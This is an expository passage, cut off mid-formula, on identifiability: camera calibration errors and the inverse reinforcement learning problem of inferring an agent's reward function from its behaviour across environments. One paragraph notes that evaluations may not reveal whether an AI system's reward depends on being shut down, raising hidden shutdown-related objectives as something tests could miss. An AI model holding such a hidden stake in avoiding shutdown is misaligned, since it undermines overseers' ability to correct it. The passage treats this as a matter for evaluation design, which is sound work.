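| 5 m | 10 mm | 10.5 mm | 5.5 m | 55 mm |
| 0.5 m | 18.2 mm | 19.1 mm | 10.5 m | 105 mm |

The true distance is 5 m in both rows. The multiplier is 2 for the wide gap and 11 for the narrow one. With the narrow gap, a measurement error as large as 5% causes an even larger distance error than the multiplier suggests. If the second image were measured 10% too tall, it would appear as tall as the first, and no finite distance would fit. Exact measurements would still determine the lens with the narrow gap, so the configuration is not degenerate, but it is close enough to degenerate that ordinary tracking errors make the answer useless.

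Mathematicians call the multiplier a condition number. *Condition numbers in multiview geometry, instability in relative pose estimation, and RANSAC* (Fan, Kileel and Kimia, 2023) computes it for the five-point and seven-point problems. It becomes very large near arrangements where two of the possible solutions merge. For example, changing x² = 9 to x² = 9.01 moves each solution by less than 0.002, but changing x² = 0, where the two solutions coincide, to x² = 0.01 moves each by 0.1.

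For five points, the method fixes four matches and the position of the fifth point in the first picture, then draws the curve in the second picture on which the fifth point would make the problem unstable. In simulated scenes, the point lay an average of 0.32 pixels from this curve in the unstable cases and 14.95 pixels from it in the stable ones. A program can therefore use this distance to check whether a sample is trustworthy before solving it, without knowing the true camera.

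Fan and colleagues also ran RANSAC on simulated scenes without mismatches. With 50 correct matches and up to two pixels of noise, the median error in the camera's rotation was above 10°, even though 50 matches contain about 2.1 million samples of five. With 150 matches the errors were smaller. They infer that RANSAC filters out noisy samples as well as mismatches, because many matches fit a solution only if noise in its own five matches has not thrown it off. After they removed every mismatch by hand from pairs of real photographs, the rotation was still wrong by more than 10° in over half the pairs. A standard program that includes refinement still had errors above 10° in 36% of pairs, although each pair had more than 50 matches that the program could use.

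### What averaging removes and what it leaves

If the 5% error in the second image is random and differs from frame to frame, the artist can measure the image many times and average the results. The typical error of an average falls as one over the square root of the number of measurements, so 100 independent measurements reduce 5% to 0.5%. Triggs and colleagues state that, with plenty of data, the uncertainty of a whole reconstruction shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the difference between the number of measurements and the number of unknowns.

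Placing a probe well reduces the need to repeat measurements. The narrow gap multiplies small errors 5.5 times as much as the wide gap, so it takes about 30 measurements at the narrow gap to match the precision of one at the wide gap.

Now suppose the tracker is accurate and the error comes from lens distortion that enlarges the part of the picture where the second object stands. Every frame gives 10.5 mm, and so does the average of ten thousand frames. If the observation rule leaves out the distortion, the estimate settles on 5.53 m with almost no apparent uncertainty. More data of the same kind leads to the candidate whose predictions come closest to the measurements, even if no candidate is correct.

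With only two objects, this wrong answer has a reprojection error of zero, because two unknowns can always be adjusted to fit two measurements of this kind. With three, no camera fits every measurement exactly, but the best-fitting camera still has a smaller squared error (0.11 mm²) than the true camera (0.25 mm²). Bundle adjustment searches for the smallest error, so if it succeeds, its answer fits the measurements at least as well as the true camera does.

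*The influence of the focus in the camera calibration process* (Ricolfe-Viala, 2024) measured how large such a hidden error can be. Ricolfe-Viala mounted a camera on a robot arm that recorded its true position, photographed a chessboard from several distances, and calibrated the camera with the usual method. About 98% of the reprojection errors were within 4.64 pixels, in an image 4,096 pixels wide, which he considered acceptable. Yet every computed camera position was too close to the chessboard, by 100 mm on average. Refocusing had slightly changed the focal length between pictures, but the model assumed a single focal length for all of them. The calibration produced a focal length about 10% below the separately measured value, and the shorter camera distance compensated for it, as in the two-lens example.

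Errors of a few pixels are large for a chessboard, and a careful operator might have been suspicious. But a second camera, whose focal length stayed constant over the distances used, had typical errors of only about one pixel, and its computed focal length was still nearly 4% too short. For both cameras, a cruder calculation before the final minimisation gave larger reprojection errors but more accurate positions.

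The pattern of the errors can reveal more than their size. Random errors should point in all directions across the picture, so if those near the edges all point outwards, the lens model is probably wrong. *Inferring bias and uncertainty in camera calibration* (2021) describes this kind of check and notes that there is usually no reference device to compare a calibrated camera against. Evaluators of language models seldom have an independent record of a system's objectives either. The check fails when another unknown can fully compensate for the mistake in the lens model, as the curved ground did in Wu's drone footage.

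The most direct remedy is to add the missing effect to the observation rule. When aerial surveyors began to estimate their cameras' internal settings and distortions during bundle adjustment, accuracy improved roughly two- to tenfold, even for cameras they had already calibrated carefully. The results also exposed previously unmeasurable defects, such as plates that did not hold the film quite flat. But each added setting is another unknown, and Triggs and colleagues warn that models with too many tend to be noisy and unstable. Ricolfe-Viala avoided this by measuring the focal length separately at known distances and holding it fixed while the solver estimated the rest. The reprojection errors grew by about a third on the first camera, but the computed positions moved closer to those the robot arm had recorded.

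## The set of reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour

Matched points give equations that the cameras must satisfy, while an agent that always takes the best available action gives inequalities. Under the agent's true reward function, each action it takes must be worth at least as much as every alternative. An investigator can keep all the reward functions that satisfy these inequalities, a collection usually called the feasible reward set. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) traces the name to a 2021 paper. Most earlier work looked for a rule that picks one reward function from the set.

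### The optimality inequalities

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the notation of Amin and Singh, a policy π is optimal exactly when

(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

The symbols have the following meanings.

- R is a list of rewards, one per state, which the agent collects on arriving in that state.
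- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that comes one step later counts γ times as much.
- Pa is a table of probabilities for action a. The entry in row s and column s′ is the chance that a takes the agent from state s to state s′.
- Pπ is the corresponding table for an agent that follows π. Each of its rows comes from the table for the action that π picks in that state.
- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

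The expression (I − γPπ)⁻¹R is the solution V of V = R + γPπV. For each state, V is the total discounted reward of an agent that starts there and follows π. PπV is the value of following the policy at the next step, and PaV is the value of taking action a once and then returning to the policy. The condition requires that no such one-step deviation increases the total discounted reward from any state, which implies that deviating for more steps doesn't increase it either.

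The investigator knows the environment and the policy, so R is the only unknown, and it appears only multiplied by known numbers. The reward functions that satisfy each inequality therefore lie on one side of a flat boundary, and those that satisfy all of them form a convex set. If two reward functions fit the behaviour, so does any average of them. The feasible rewards always form a single connected piece, unlike the camera problem, where five tracked points can leave as many as ten separate solutions.

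The difference between equations and inequalities also affects the number of probes needed. An equation usually removes one degree of freedom, whereas an inequality cuts off part of the set but usually leaves its dimension unchanged. For an optimal agent, then, an investigator can only narrow the range of possible rewards, and can't use the number of unknowns to work out how many observations would determine the reward exactly.

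### A mouse in three chambers

Suppose a psychologist puts a mouse in a row of three connected chambers. At each step the mouse tries to go left or right, and it stays where it is if there is no chamber on that side. Its rewards for being in the left, middle and right chambers after a step are l, m and r, and the discount factor γ is ½. The psychologist sees that the mouse always goes right and stays in the right chamber once it gets there.

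Working backwards from the right chamber, the values are

- V(right) = r + ½V(right), so V(right) = 2r
- V(middle) = m + ½ × 2r = m + r
- V(left) = l + ½(m + r)

In each chamber, going right must be worth at least as much as going left.

| Mouse is in | Value of going right | Value of going left | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left chamber | m + r | l + ½(m + r) | l ≤ ½(m + r) |
| Middle chamber | 2r | l + ½(m + r) | l ≤ ½(3r − m) |
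| Right chamber | 2r | m + r | m ≤ r |

The middle row adds no constraint because it follows from the other two. As with tracked points, there are more observations than independent constraints.

Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not affect any of the inequalities. They also force r to be larger than l unless all three rewards are equal. We can therefore choose units in which l = 0 and r = 1, and the inequalities reduce to

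−1 ≤ m ≤ 1

The mouse may find the middle chamber as attractive as the right one, or it may dislike the middle chamber and cross it only to reach the other side. Watching the mouse for another year in the same chambers would not show which is true.

Ng and Russell's rule for choosing one reward function favours large gaps between the observed action and the next best, and subtracts a penalty for large rewards. If we apply the rule here and limit each reward to between −1 and 1, the answer depends on the size λ of the penalty. With λ = 0.5 the rule gives m = 0 in our units, and with λ = 1.5 it gives m = 0.5. When λ is above 3, it sets every reward to zero. The mouse's behaviour is the same in all these cases, so the rule, like a prior on a camera's focal length, selects an answer that the observations don't determine.

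The psychologist also needs to see what the mouse does in every chamber. Suppose it starts in the right chamber and never leaves. Rewards of 1.5 for the left chamber, −1 for the middle and 1 for the right would explain this. Staying is worth 2, while crossing to the left chamber and remaining there is worth −1 + ½ × 3 = 0.5. A mouse with these rewards likes the left chamber best but won't cross the middle to reach it. If it had started in the left chamber, it would have stayed there too.

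### Adding another environment

Now the psychologist closes the door between the middle and right chambers and puts the mouse on the left. If it goes to the middle chamber and stays, m must be at least l, which is 0 in our units. Both experiments concern the same reward function, so the psychologist can intersect the two sets:

−1 ≤ m ≤ 1 from the open chambers, and m ≥ 0 from the closed door, so 0 ≤ m ≤ 1

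Amin and Singh write K(E, π) for the set of rewards consistent with policy π in environment E. They intersect these sets, as a camera calibration solver intersects the sets it gets from its tracks. The true reward stays in the intersection as long as the agent is optimal and its reward function does not change.

Some environments rule out no further reward functions. Suppose the psychologist reopens the door and adds a tube that takes a mouse going right from the left chamber directly to the right one. A mouse with any value of m between −1 and 1 would still go right everywhere, so the psychologist could have known in advance that the experiment was useless. The closed door helps because mice with different values of m react to it differently.

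Real agents are seldom exactly optimal, and one remedy resembles the tolerance bands for noisy tracks. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assign each demonstrator a level of suboptimality, turn it into a linear constraint on the reward, and intersect the sets from all the demonstrators. They characterise exactly when a new demonstrator makes the joint set smaller. As with the tolerance for an image, the guarantee depends on declaring a large enough level. (An agent whose way of making decisions is itself unknown is a harder case.)

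Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how far the agent's performance falls short of the best possible under each candidate reward. With m = 1.1, a mouse in the right chamber would do best to move back and forth between the right and middle chambers, which is worth about 2.13, against 2 for staying, so the shortfall is 0.13. With m = 2, the shortfall is 1.33. The strict inequalities exclude both values of m, but a psychologist who suspects that the mouse is slightly careless might keep m = 1.1. Another reason for the change is that, as Lazzati and colleagues prove, no method can estimate the feasible set efficiently without further assumptions when the number of states is very large.

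### Ambiguity that no environment removes

Amin and Singh separate two causes of ambiguity. Experimental ambiguity remains when two reward functions both fit the behaviour seen in the environments tried so far but would lead to different behaviour in another environment. The value of m is an example. Representational ambiguity remains whatever environments are tried, because the reward functions predict the same behaviour in every environment or because one of the functions is compatible with any behaviour.

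Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, is a representational change, meaning that it leaves the agent's choices the same in every environment. For example, Amin and Singh take the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 and subtract 1, then divide by 3, to get the equivalent rewards 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. They prove that for rewards attached to states, scaling and adding constants are the only changes with this property. An investigator can remove this ambiguity by rescaling the rewards so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1.

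Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the agent's best behaviour only if the agent collects that constant whatever it does. Suppose a mouse can end the episode by taking an exit, after which it collects no more reward. It will hurry to the exit if it loses 1 at every step, and avoid the exit if it gains 1 at every step.

The all-zero reward is a different problem because it fits any behaviour. A mouse that values every chamber equally has no reason to prefer any action, so all the inequalities hold with both sides equal, and no experiment can make them fail. But the all-zero reward does not predict that the mouse will go right, and investigators normally exclude it by assuming that the agent wants something. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that a stronger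 assumption about ties would also exclude it. If an indifferent agent takes each of its equally good actions some of the time, a mouse that never goes left cannot be indifferent.

The scale of a reward function resembles the scale of a reconstruction because multiplying everything by one number changes nothing the investigator can observe. But a house has a definite size that a surveyor could measure with a tape, whereas a reward of 4 in place of 2 may be only a change of units. According to Amin and Singh, an investigator who knows the reward up to scaling and constants has missed nothing about the agent's incentives. For the same reason, choices alone do not show whether one agent wants something more strongly than another does. Another difference is that the all-zero reward has no useful counterpart in match moving, because shrinking a scene to zero size would put every point at the camera's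 position, where the projection is undefined.

### Potential shaping

So far each reward has belonged to a state. Skalse and colleagues allow it to depend on the whole step R(s, a, s′), meaning the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches. This permits a further disguise called potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s), the potential, for each state, and replace the reward with

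R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the three chambers, one possible reward function gives 1 for ending a step in the right-hand chamber and 0 otherwise. One possible potential is 2 in the middle chamber and 0 in the others.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left to middle | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Middle to left | 0 | −2 | −2 |
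| Middle to right | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Right to middle | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Right, stay | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so it never changes which action is best. This holds even though the new rewards make it look as if the mouse enjoys entering the middle chamber and hates leaving it. From the left chamber, always going right is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 under the original rewards and 1 − ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 under the new ones. From the middle chamber, going right is worth 2 originally and 0 after shaping, while going left and staying there is worth 0 originally and −2 after shaping, so going right is better by 2 in both cases.

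Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential-based shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also showed that, without further knowledge of the environment, shaping and positive linear changes are the only changes to the reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping when episodes never end. For example, if γ is ½ and the potential is −2 everywhere, shaping adds 1 to the reward at every step.

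How much of the ambiguity is representational therefore depends on the form of reward function the investigator allows. If rewards depend only on the state, as Amin and Singh assume, only shaping with a constant potential preserves that form. This restriction is useful if it holds for the agent, much as assuming square pixels is useful if the camera has them.

Rewards that depend on the state and the action, but not on where the action leads, are an intermediate case. In the three chambers each action has only one possible result, so we can attach the numbers in the table to actions. Going right from the left chamber then earns a reward of 0 under the original rewards and 1 under the new ones. While the door between the left and middle chambers is open, no observation can distinguish a mouse with the original rewards from one with the new rewards. If we close it, the mouse with the new rewards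 will push at the door indefinitely, collecting 1 each time, while the other mouse has no reason to.

For this form of reward, shaping is thus an experimental ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that, for agents that randomise their choices in a particular way, observing behaviour under the same reward function in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines that function up to a constant.

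*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes another remedy, which economists who study the same model have often used. They fix the reward of one action in each state, and the agent's choice probabilities then determine the rewards of all the other actions. A well-known study of when to replace bus engines fixes the reward of replacement, whose cost is part of the model. For the mouse, knowing that going left always has a reward of zero would rule out the shaped rewards, which give it −2 in the middle chamber. If the psychologist only guessed this, the calculation would still give a single answer, and the mouse's behaviour with the door closed could show that answer to be wrong.

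### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function that maps each reward function to what an investigator would observe with unlimited data. Two reward functions belong to the same equivalence class, in the sense used for cameras, if the data source maps them to the same observations. These classes form the data source's invariance partition.

A noisily rational agent usually takes good actions but sometimes takes worse ones. In a common model called Boltzmann rationality, the agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how consistently the agent chooses. The noise gives the investigator more information. With l = 0, r = 1 and β = 2, a mouse with m = 0 goes right 73% of the time from the left chamber and 88% from the right one. A mouse with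 m = 0.5 goes right 82% and 73% of the time. Both mice prefer going right everywhere, so the optimality inequalities can't distinguish them, but their choice frequencies can.

With optimal choices, the psychologist learned only that one value was at least as large as another. Each frequency gives an equation for the size of the difference. But doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the frequencies unchanged, just as doubling both the focal length and the distance leaves an image the same height, so the psychologist can determine the scale of the rewards only if β is known.

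Even a noisily rational agent's choices do not reveal whether its reward has been shaped. Shaping lowers every Q in a state by the same amount, which multiplies each exp(βQ(a)) by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The choices also leave open how the reward is divided among chance outcomes. If an action leads to either of two results with equal probability, raising the reward for one by 5 and lowering the reward for the other by 5 keeps the average the same. Skalse and colleagues call this "redistribution".

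Another kind of data comes from someone judging which of two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) is better. The judgements are either always correct or include errors that become rarer as the difference in reward grows. The table gives the main results for a single, known environment.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Every best action in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
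| Choice probabilities of a noisily rational agent | Shaping and redistribution |
| Exact comparisons of complete trajectories | Positive scaling, shaping with an equal potential in all starting states, rewards for unreachable steps, and sometimes more |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with an equal potential in all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Exact comparisons of trajectory fragments | Positive scaling, rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zeros at zero |
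| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only rewards for impossible steps |

Noisy comparisons of fragments can determine the size of each step's reward because a fragment can be a single step, or no step at all. If p is the probability of preferring a particular step to nothing happening, the step's reward is log(p/(1 − p))/β. With β = 1, someone who prefers the step 73% of the time gives it a reward of about 1. Exact comparisons would show only that the reward is positive. Skalse and colleagues stress that this precision requires unlimited data and errors of exactly the assumed form, and most other kinds of noise would not reveal the sizes of rewards.

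Observations cannot cover states the agent cannot reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for one class of noisy agents to continuous states and actions. There too, the reward can be changed by shaping, or in any way on events that never occur, and still fit the agent's behaviour.

An investigator can also use the partitions to rank data sources by ambiguity. One source is no more ambiguous than another if any two reward functions that give the same data from the first also give the same data from the second. For example, a noisily rational agent's choice probabilities are less ambiguous than a list of the best actions, because the best action is always the most probable. Some sources can't be ranked against each other. The values of individual actions reveal the shaping term but not redistribution, while the total rewards of complete trajectories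 reveal redistribution but not all shaping, so having both leaves less ambiguity than having either alone.

This ranking assumes unlimited data, and small samples can reverse it. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured the volume of the feasible set after five pieces of feedback of a single type. Demonstrations left the smallest set. Each one implies that the chosen actions are better than many alternatives, while an exact comparison gives one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set. Larian and colleagues also show that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some ambiguity.

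### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

An evaluator may not need to know the whole reward function to answer a question. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward function still in the feasible set gives the same answer. A question's ambiguity tolerance is the amount of ambiguity that does not affect its answer. Skalse and colleagues use the same partitions to test whether any two reward functions that the data cannot separate give the same answer.

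In the original three chambers, the mouse prefers the right chamber to the left one for every feasible value of m, from −1 to 1. The psychologist can therefore establish this preference with one experiment, provided the mouse isn't indifferent to everything. That experiment doesn't show whether the mouse dislikes the middle chamber, because some feasible values of m are negative and others are positive. The experiment with the closed door does show this, without determining the exact value of m.

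Whether the data are sufficient therefore depends on the purpose of the inference. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) observe that a wrong account of an agent's intentions is acceptable to someone who only wants to imitate the agent, if it helps them do so, but not to someone trying to understand the agent's motives.

Most of the sources in the table are good enough for choosing the best policy in the environment that supplied the data. But exact comparisons of fragments can fail, because the order of three rewards does not determine whether the middle one is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is better if the rewards are 0, 1 and 10, but worse if they are 0, 9 and 10.

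Predicting an agent's behaviour in a new environment can require knowing much more about its reward function. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. One explanation is that only x is rewarding. Another is that a square y on the way is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through y when that requires no detour. Both explanations predict the same moves in the first maze. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding, and in another maze, where x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y.

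Redistribution can produce a more serious disagreement. Suppose pressing a lever sends a mouse down chute A or chute B with equal probability, which ends the experiment, and not pressing earns no reward. One mouse has a reward of 1 for each chute. Another has 10 for A and −8 for B. Pressing gives both an average reward of 1, so both press, and if they are noisily rational they press equally often. If the experimenter then changes the lever so that it always leads to B, the first mouse keeps pressing and the second stops.

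The change need not be that large. Suppose a mouse has a reward of 102 for A and −100 for B. Pressing is still worth 1 in the original apparatus. If the probability of B rises from 50% to 51%, pressing is worth 0.49 × 102 − 0.51 × 100 = −1.02, and the mouse should stop. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities of two environments differ, some reward function fits all the agent's choices in the first and gives those actions any chosen average reward in the second. Limiting the size of rewards would weaken this conclusion, as would assuming that rewards do not depend on the result of an action.

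Comparisons of complete trajectories can also help. They would reveal that the second mouse prefers A to B, even if the lever never favours either. An evaluator can ask a language model for such comparisons, but the answers help only if they reflect the reward function behind the model's behaviour.

Even for a new environment, the evaluator may not need to identify the reward completely. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward can transfer to new environments despite some ambiguity if the observed environments have linearly independent transition matrices. This means that none of these tables of probabilities is a weighted sum of the others.

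## How many environments it takes to recover a reward function

A new environment narrows the feasible set only if some of the remaining reward functions would lead to different behaviour in it. The number of environments needed therefore depends on how freely the experimenter can design them. Amin and Singh begin with an experimenter who can decide where every action leads from every state. The number needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, and about 21 environments are enough for 100 states.

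### A binary search over gambles

The agent has two actions in every state. To find the best of 100 states, the experimenter arranges them in pairs. Within a pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state, so the agent settles in the one with the higher reward. One environment can hold all 50 pairs, which leaves 50 candidates. Pairing the remaining candidates in each new environment leaves 25, then 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1, so the search takes seven environments. The experimenter can find the worst state with another seven by keeping the lower-reward state from each pair instead.

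The experimenter then makes the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state, one action keeps the agent there forever. The other is a gamble that sends it to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. If the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1, the gamble is worth p per step on average, so if the agent stays, the state's reward is at least p. Each choice halves the range of possible rewards. For a state whose true reward is 0.7, the search goes as follows.

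| Environment | Chance of the best state | Agent's choice | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Stay | 0.5–1 |
| 2 | 75% | Gamble | 0.5–0.75 |
| 3 | 62.5% | Stay | 0.625–0.75 |
| 4 | 68.8% | Stay | 0.688–0.75 |
| 5 | 71.9% | Gamble | 0.688–0.719 |
| 6 | 70.3% | Gamble | 0.688–0.703 |
| 7 | 69.5% | Stay | 0.695–0.703 |

The other 97 states go through the same search in the same seven environments, each with its own value of p. That makes 21 environments for an accuracy of 0.01. (An experimenter who looked for the best and worst states simultaneously could manage with 14.)

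Amin and Singh give the number of environments needed to recover a reward function as O(log(d/ε)) for d states and an accuracy of ε, which means it grows no faster than a constant times log(d/ε). Making the answer ten times as accurate adds three or four environments, and multiplying the number of states by ten adds about seven.

### What a single environment reveals

The total is so low because each environment reveals the agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do in each of the 100 states, so 21 environments supply 2,100 choices. By contrast, a mouse that walks through a maze once shows only the choices it makes along its path.

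Information theory limits how far any design could improve on this, because n yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. Suppose the investigator already knows the best and worst states and wants the other 98 rewards to within 0.01. Each reward could lie in any of 50 ranges of width 0.02, which gives 50⁹⁸ combinations, slightly more than 2⁵⁵³. No method can therefore guarantee this accuracy with fewer than 554 answers. At 100 answers per environment, that requires at least six environments.

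If each experiment yields only one choice, the minimum is 554 experiments. The binary search would then take 686 gambles, plus 148 comparisons to find the best and worst states. The number of experiments is roughly proportional to the number of states. Amin and Singh's logarithmic result depends on getting more answers from each environment as the number of states grows, and an evaluator who asks one yes-or-no question at a time can't do that.

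### Choosing among mazes

Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who has to choose from a fixed collection of environments, because some environments can't be built. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't make a mouse get from one corner to the opposite one in a single step. For each environment, their greedy algorithm finds the policy the agent might follow that would rule out the smallest volume of the feasible set. It picks the environment where that volume is largest, observes the agent there, and repeats.

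The greedy algorithm has a guarantee because returns diminish, meaning that a given result never removes more volume late in the sequence than it would have earlier. Suppose the best possible strategy is guaranteed to remove a certain volume with n environments. If the starting volume is V, the greedy algorithm comes within ε of that amount after n ln(V/ε) environments. If ε is 1% of V, it needs at most about 4.6 times as many environments as the best strategy.

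With 100 states, this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Narrowing the range of every reward by only 4.5% removes 99% of the feasible set's volume, because 0.955¹⁰⁰ is about 0.01. An investigator could therefore eliminate nearly all of that volume and still know very little about the reward in any particular state.

The algorithm did much better in simulation than the guarantee requires. Amin and Singh used a 10 by 10 grid in which one square had a reward of 10, five squares had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The experimenter could only add or remove walls. They measured the largest error in the estimated reward of any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

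After 25 mazes, the greedy algorithm had an error of 0.27, while the better of two methods that drew mazes at random had an error of 0.97, which the greedy algorithm had reached after 16 mazes. An error of 0.97 is nearly as large as the reward of the five lesser squares, so it can leave the investigator unsure whether those squares are rewarding. With a single maze, the error was above 5, even with the best of 100 random mazes and the best of ten penalties in Ng and Russell's selection rule.

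The greedy program compared only ten randomly generated mazes in each round, so choosing among even a few mazes helped. The random methods had almost stopped improving by the end, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no further information. But the simulated agent was optimal, and these figures come from the version of the experiment where the investigator saw its whole policy.

Larian and colleagues use a similar greedy method for teaching. Their teacher already knows the reward function and looks for a small set of environments and feedback that will convey it to a learner. The method used between 4 and 12 environments on average, from a pool of several dozen, depending on the task and the type of feedback. In the grid worlds, the learner then acted optimally in ten environments it had not seen. Feedback chosen at random came from slightly more environments, between 5 and 15 on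 average, but left the learner with worse policies.

Their lava task suggests why. Touching lava carried by far the largest penalty, but two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it, so most random comparisons gave no information about the penalty. A teacher who knows about the lava can choose comparisons that involve it, so an investigator who is still trying to find out what matters should expect to need more comparisons than a teacher does.

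### Two noisily rational experts

Noisily rational agents can reveal their rewards in far fewer environments, because the frequency of each choice is a number rather than a yes or no. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that two environments can be enough if they are sufficiently different. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an investigator can check whether they are by computing a rank.

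Their agents, which they call experts, maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their choices. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s satisfies

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this leads to state s′, and V(s) is the total value of being in state s. The investigator knows everything on the right-hand side except V. Any choice of V gives a reward function that fits the behaviour, and these reward functions differ from one another by potential shaping. Observing one expert therefore leaves one free number per state.

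A second expert with the same reward function must satisfy the same kind of equation, with its own V. Setting the two expressions for r(s, a) equal gives one equation for each state and action, with 2|S| unknown values, where |S| is the number of states. For each action, the investigator places the two experts' matrices, I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂, side by side, then stacks these blocks for all the actions. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank can never be 2|S|, because adding a constant to every reward leaves both experts' behaviour unchanged.

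Suppose an expert can stay where it is or switch between two rooms, A and B. With a discount factor of ½, it switches 62% of the time from A and 38% of the time from B. It might be earning 1 for every step that begins in B, or ½ for every step that ends in B. Both rewards predict the same behaviour, because a step that ends in B is followed by one that begins there, and a reward of 1 on the next step is worth ½ now.

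We can add an expert with the same reward function but a discount factor of 0, which cares only about the current step. If rewards depend on where a step begins, this expert has no reason to prefer either action and switches half the time. If they depend on where a step ends, it switches from A to B 62% of the time. Observing this expert therefore shows whether rewards depend on where a step begins or ends, as the matrix confirms.

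| Equation for | V(A), first expert | V(B), first expert | V(A), second expert | V(B), second expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in A | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Staying in B | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Switching from A | 1 | −½ | 1 | 0 |
| Switching from B | −½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two "staying" rows have the same sum as the two "switching" rows, and the four rows have no other linear dependence. The rank is therefore 3, which equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the example passes.

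If someone locks the door between the rooms, both actions leave the expert where it is. The "switching" rows become copies of the "staying" rows, the rank falls to 2, and the expert's behavior no longer determines the reward function. An expert that loves room A and one that hates it now behave identically, because neither can choose its room.

Most pairs of environments that Rolland and colleagues tried met the rank condition. In 100 trials with 18 states, five actions and randomly generated transition probabilities, the rank was always the required 35. On a 100-square grid, a pair met the condition as long as the expert's moves went wrong at different rates in the two environments.

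Two environments are far fewer than 21, but the theorem assumes the investigator knows every choice probability exactly. Measuring a probability near 50% with a typical error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 observations of the same choice, and the investigator has to do this in every state. Rolland and colleagues extend the result to a wider class of noise models, but the investigator still has to know which model applies.

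### Variables the agent cannot influence

The locked door is an extreme case of a common problem. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can then determine the reward function, even if the weather behaves differently in each expert's environment. For example, an agent might gain 5 every time the wind blows from the north. Its actions can't change how likely a north wind is, so this bonus never affects what it does.

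Rolland and colleagues illustrate the result with a grid in which wind pushes the agent around. Each expert faced a different pattern of winds. Adding experts narrowed the possible rewards until there were four, after which more experts made no difference. They conjecture that this number is related to the number of wind directions. The reward was still not identifiable, but every reward function that fitted the four experts' data also gave an optimal policy under new wind patterns.

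Outside knowledge about the reward can also help identify it. In a model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates on its own, the matrix for two experts had rank 552, but identifying the reward required rank 799. Once the investigator assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the data determined all three weights exactly.

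The remaining ambiguity is harmless only while the agent cannot control the variable. If the agent acquired a machine that could change the wind, the bonus for north winds would start to affect its behavior, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier observations. AI evaluations can have the same gap. If nothing an AI system does in any test affects whether someone shuts it down, the tests cannot show how its reward depends on being shut down. An evaluator could close the gap by adding an environment in which the system's actions do affect whether it is shut down.

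### When the investigator has to learn the environment

The results so far assume that the investigator knows where each action leads. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much data it takes to learn this well enough to estimate the feasible set. Their investigator can pick any state, action and time step and observe one randomly drawn next state. With probability at least 1 − δ, every reward function in the true set must be within ε everywhere of some reward function in the estimated set, and vice versa.

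If there are S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, then for any method there is some environment that requires at least on the order of

(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

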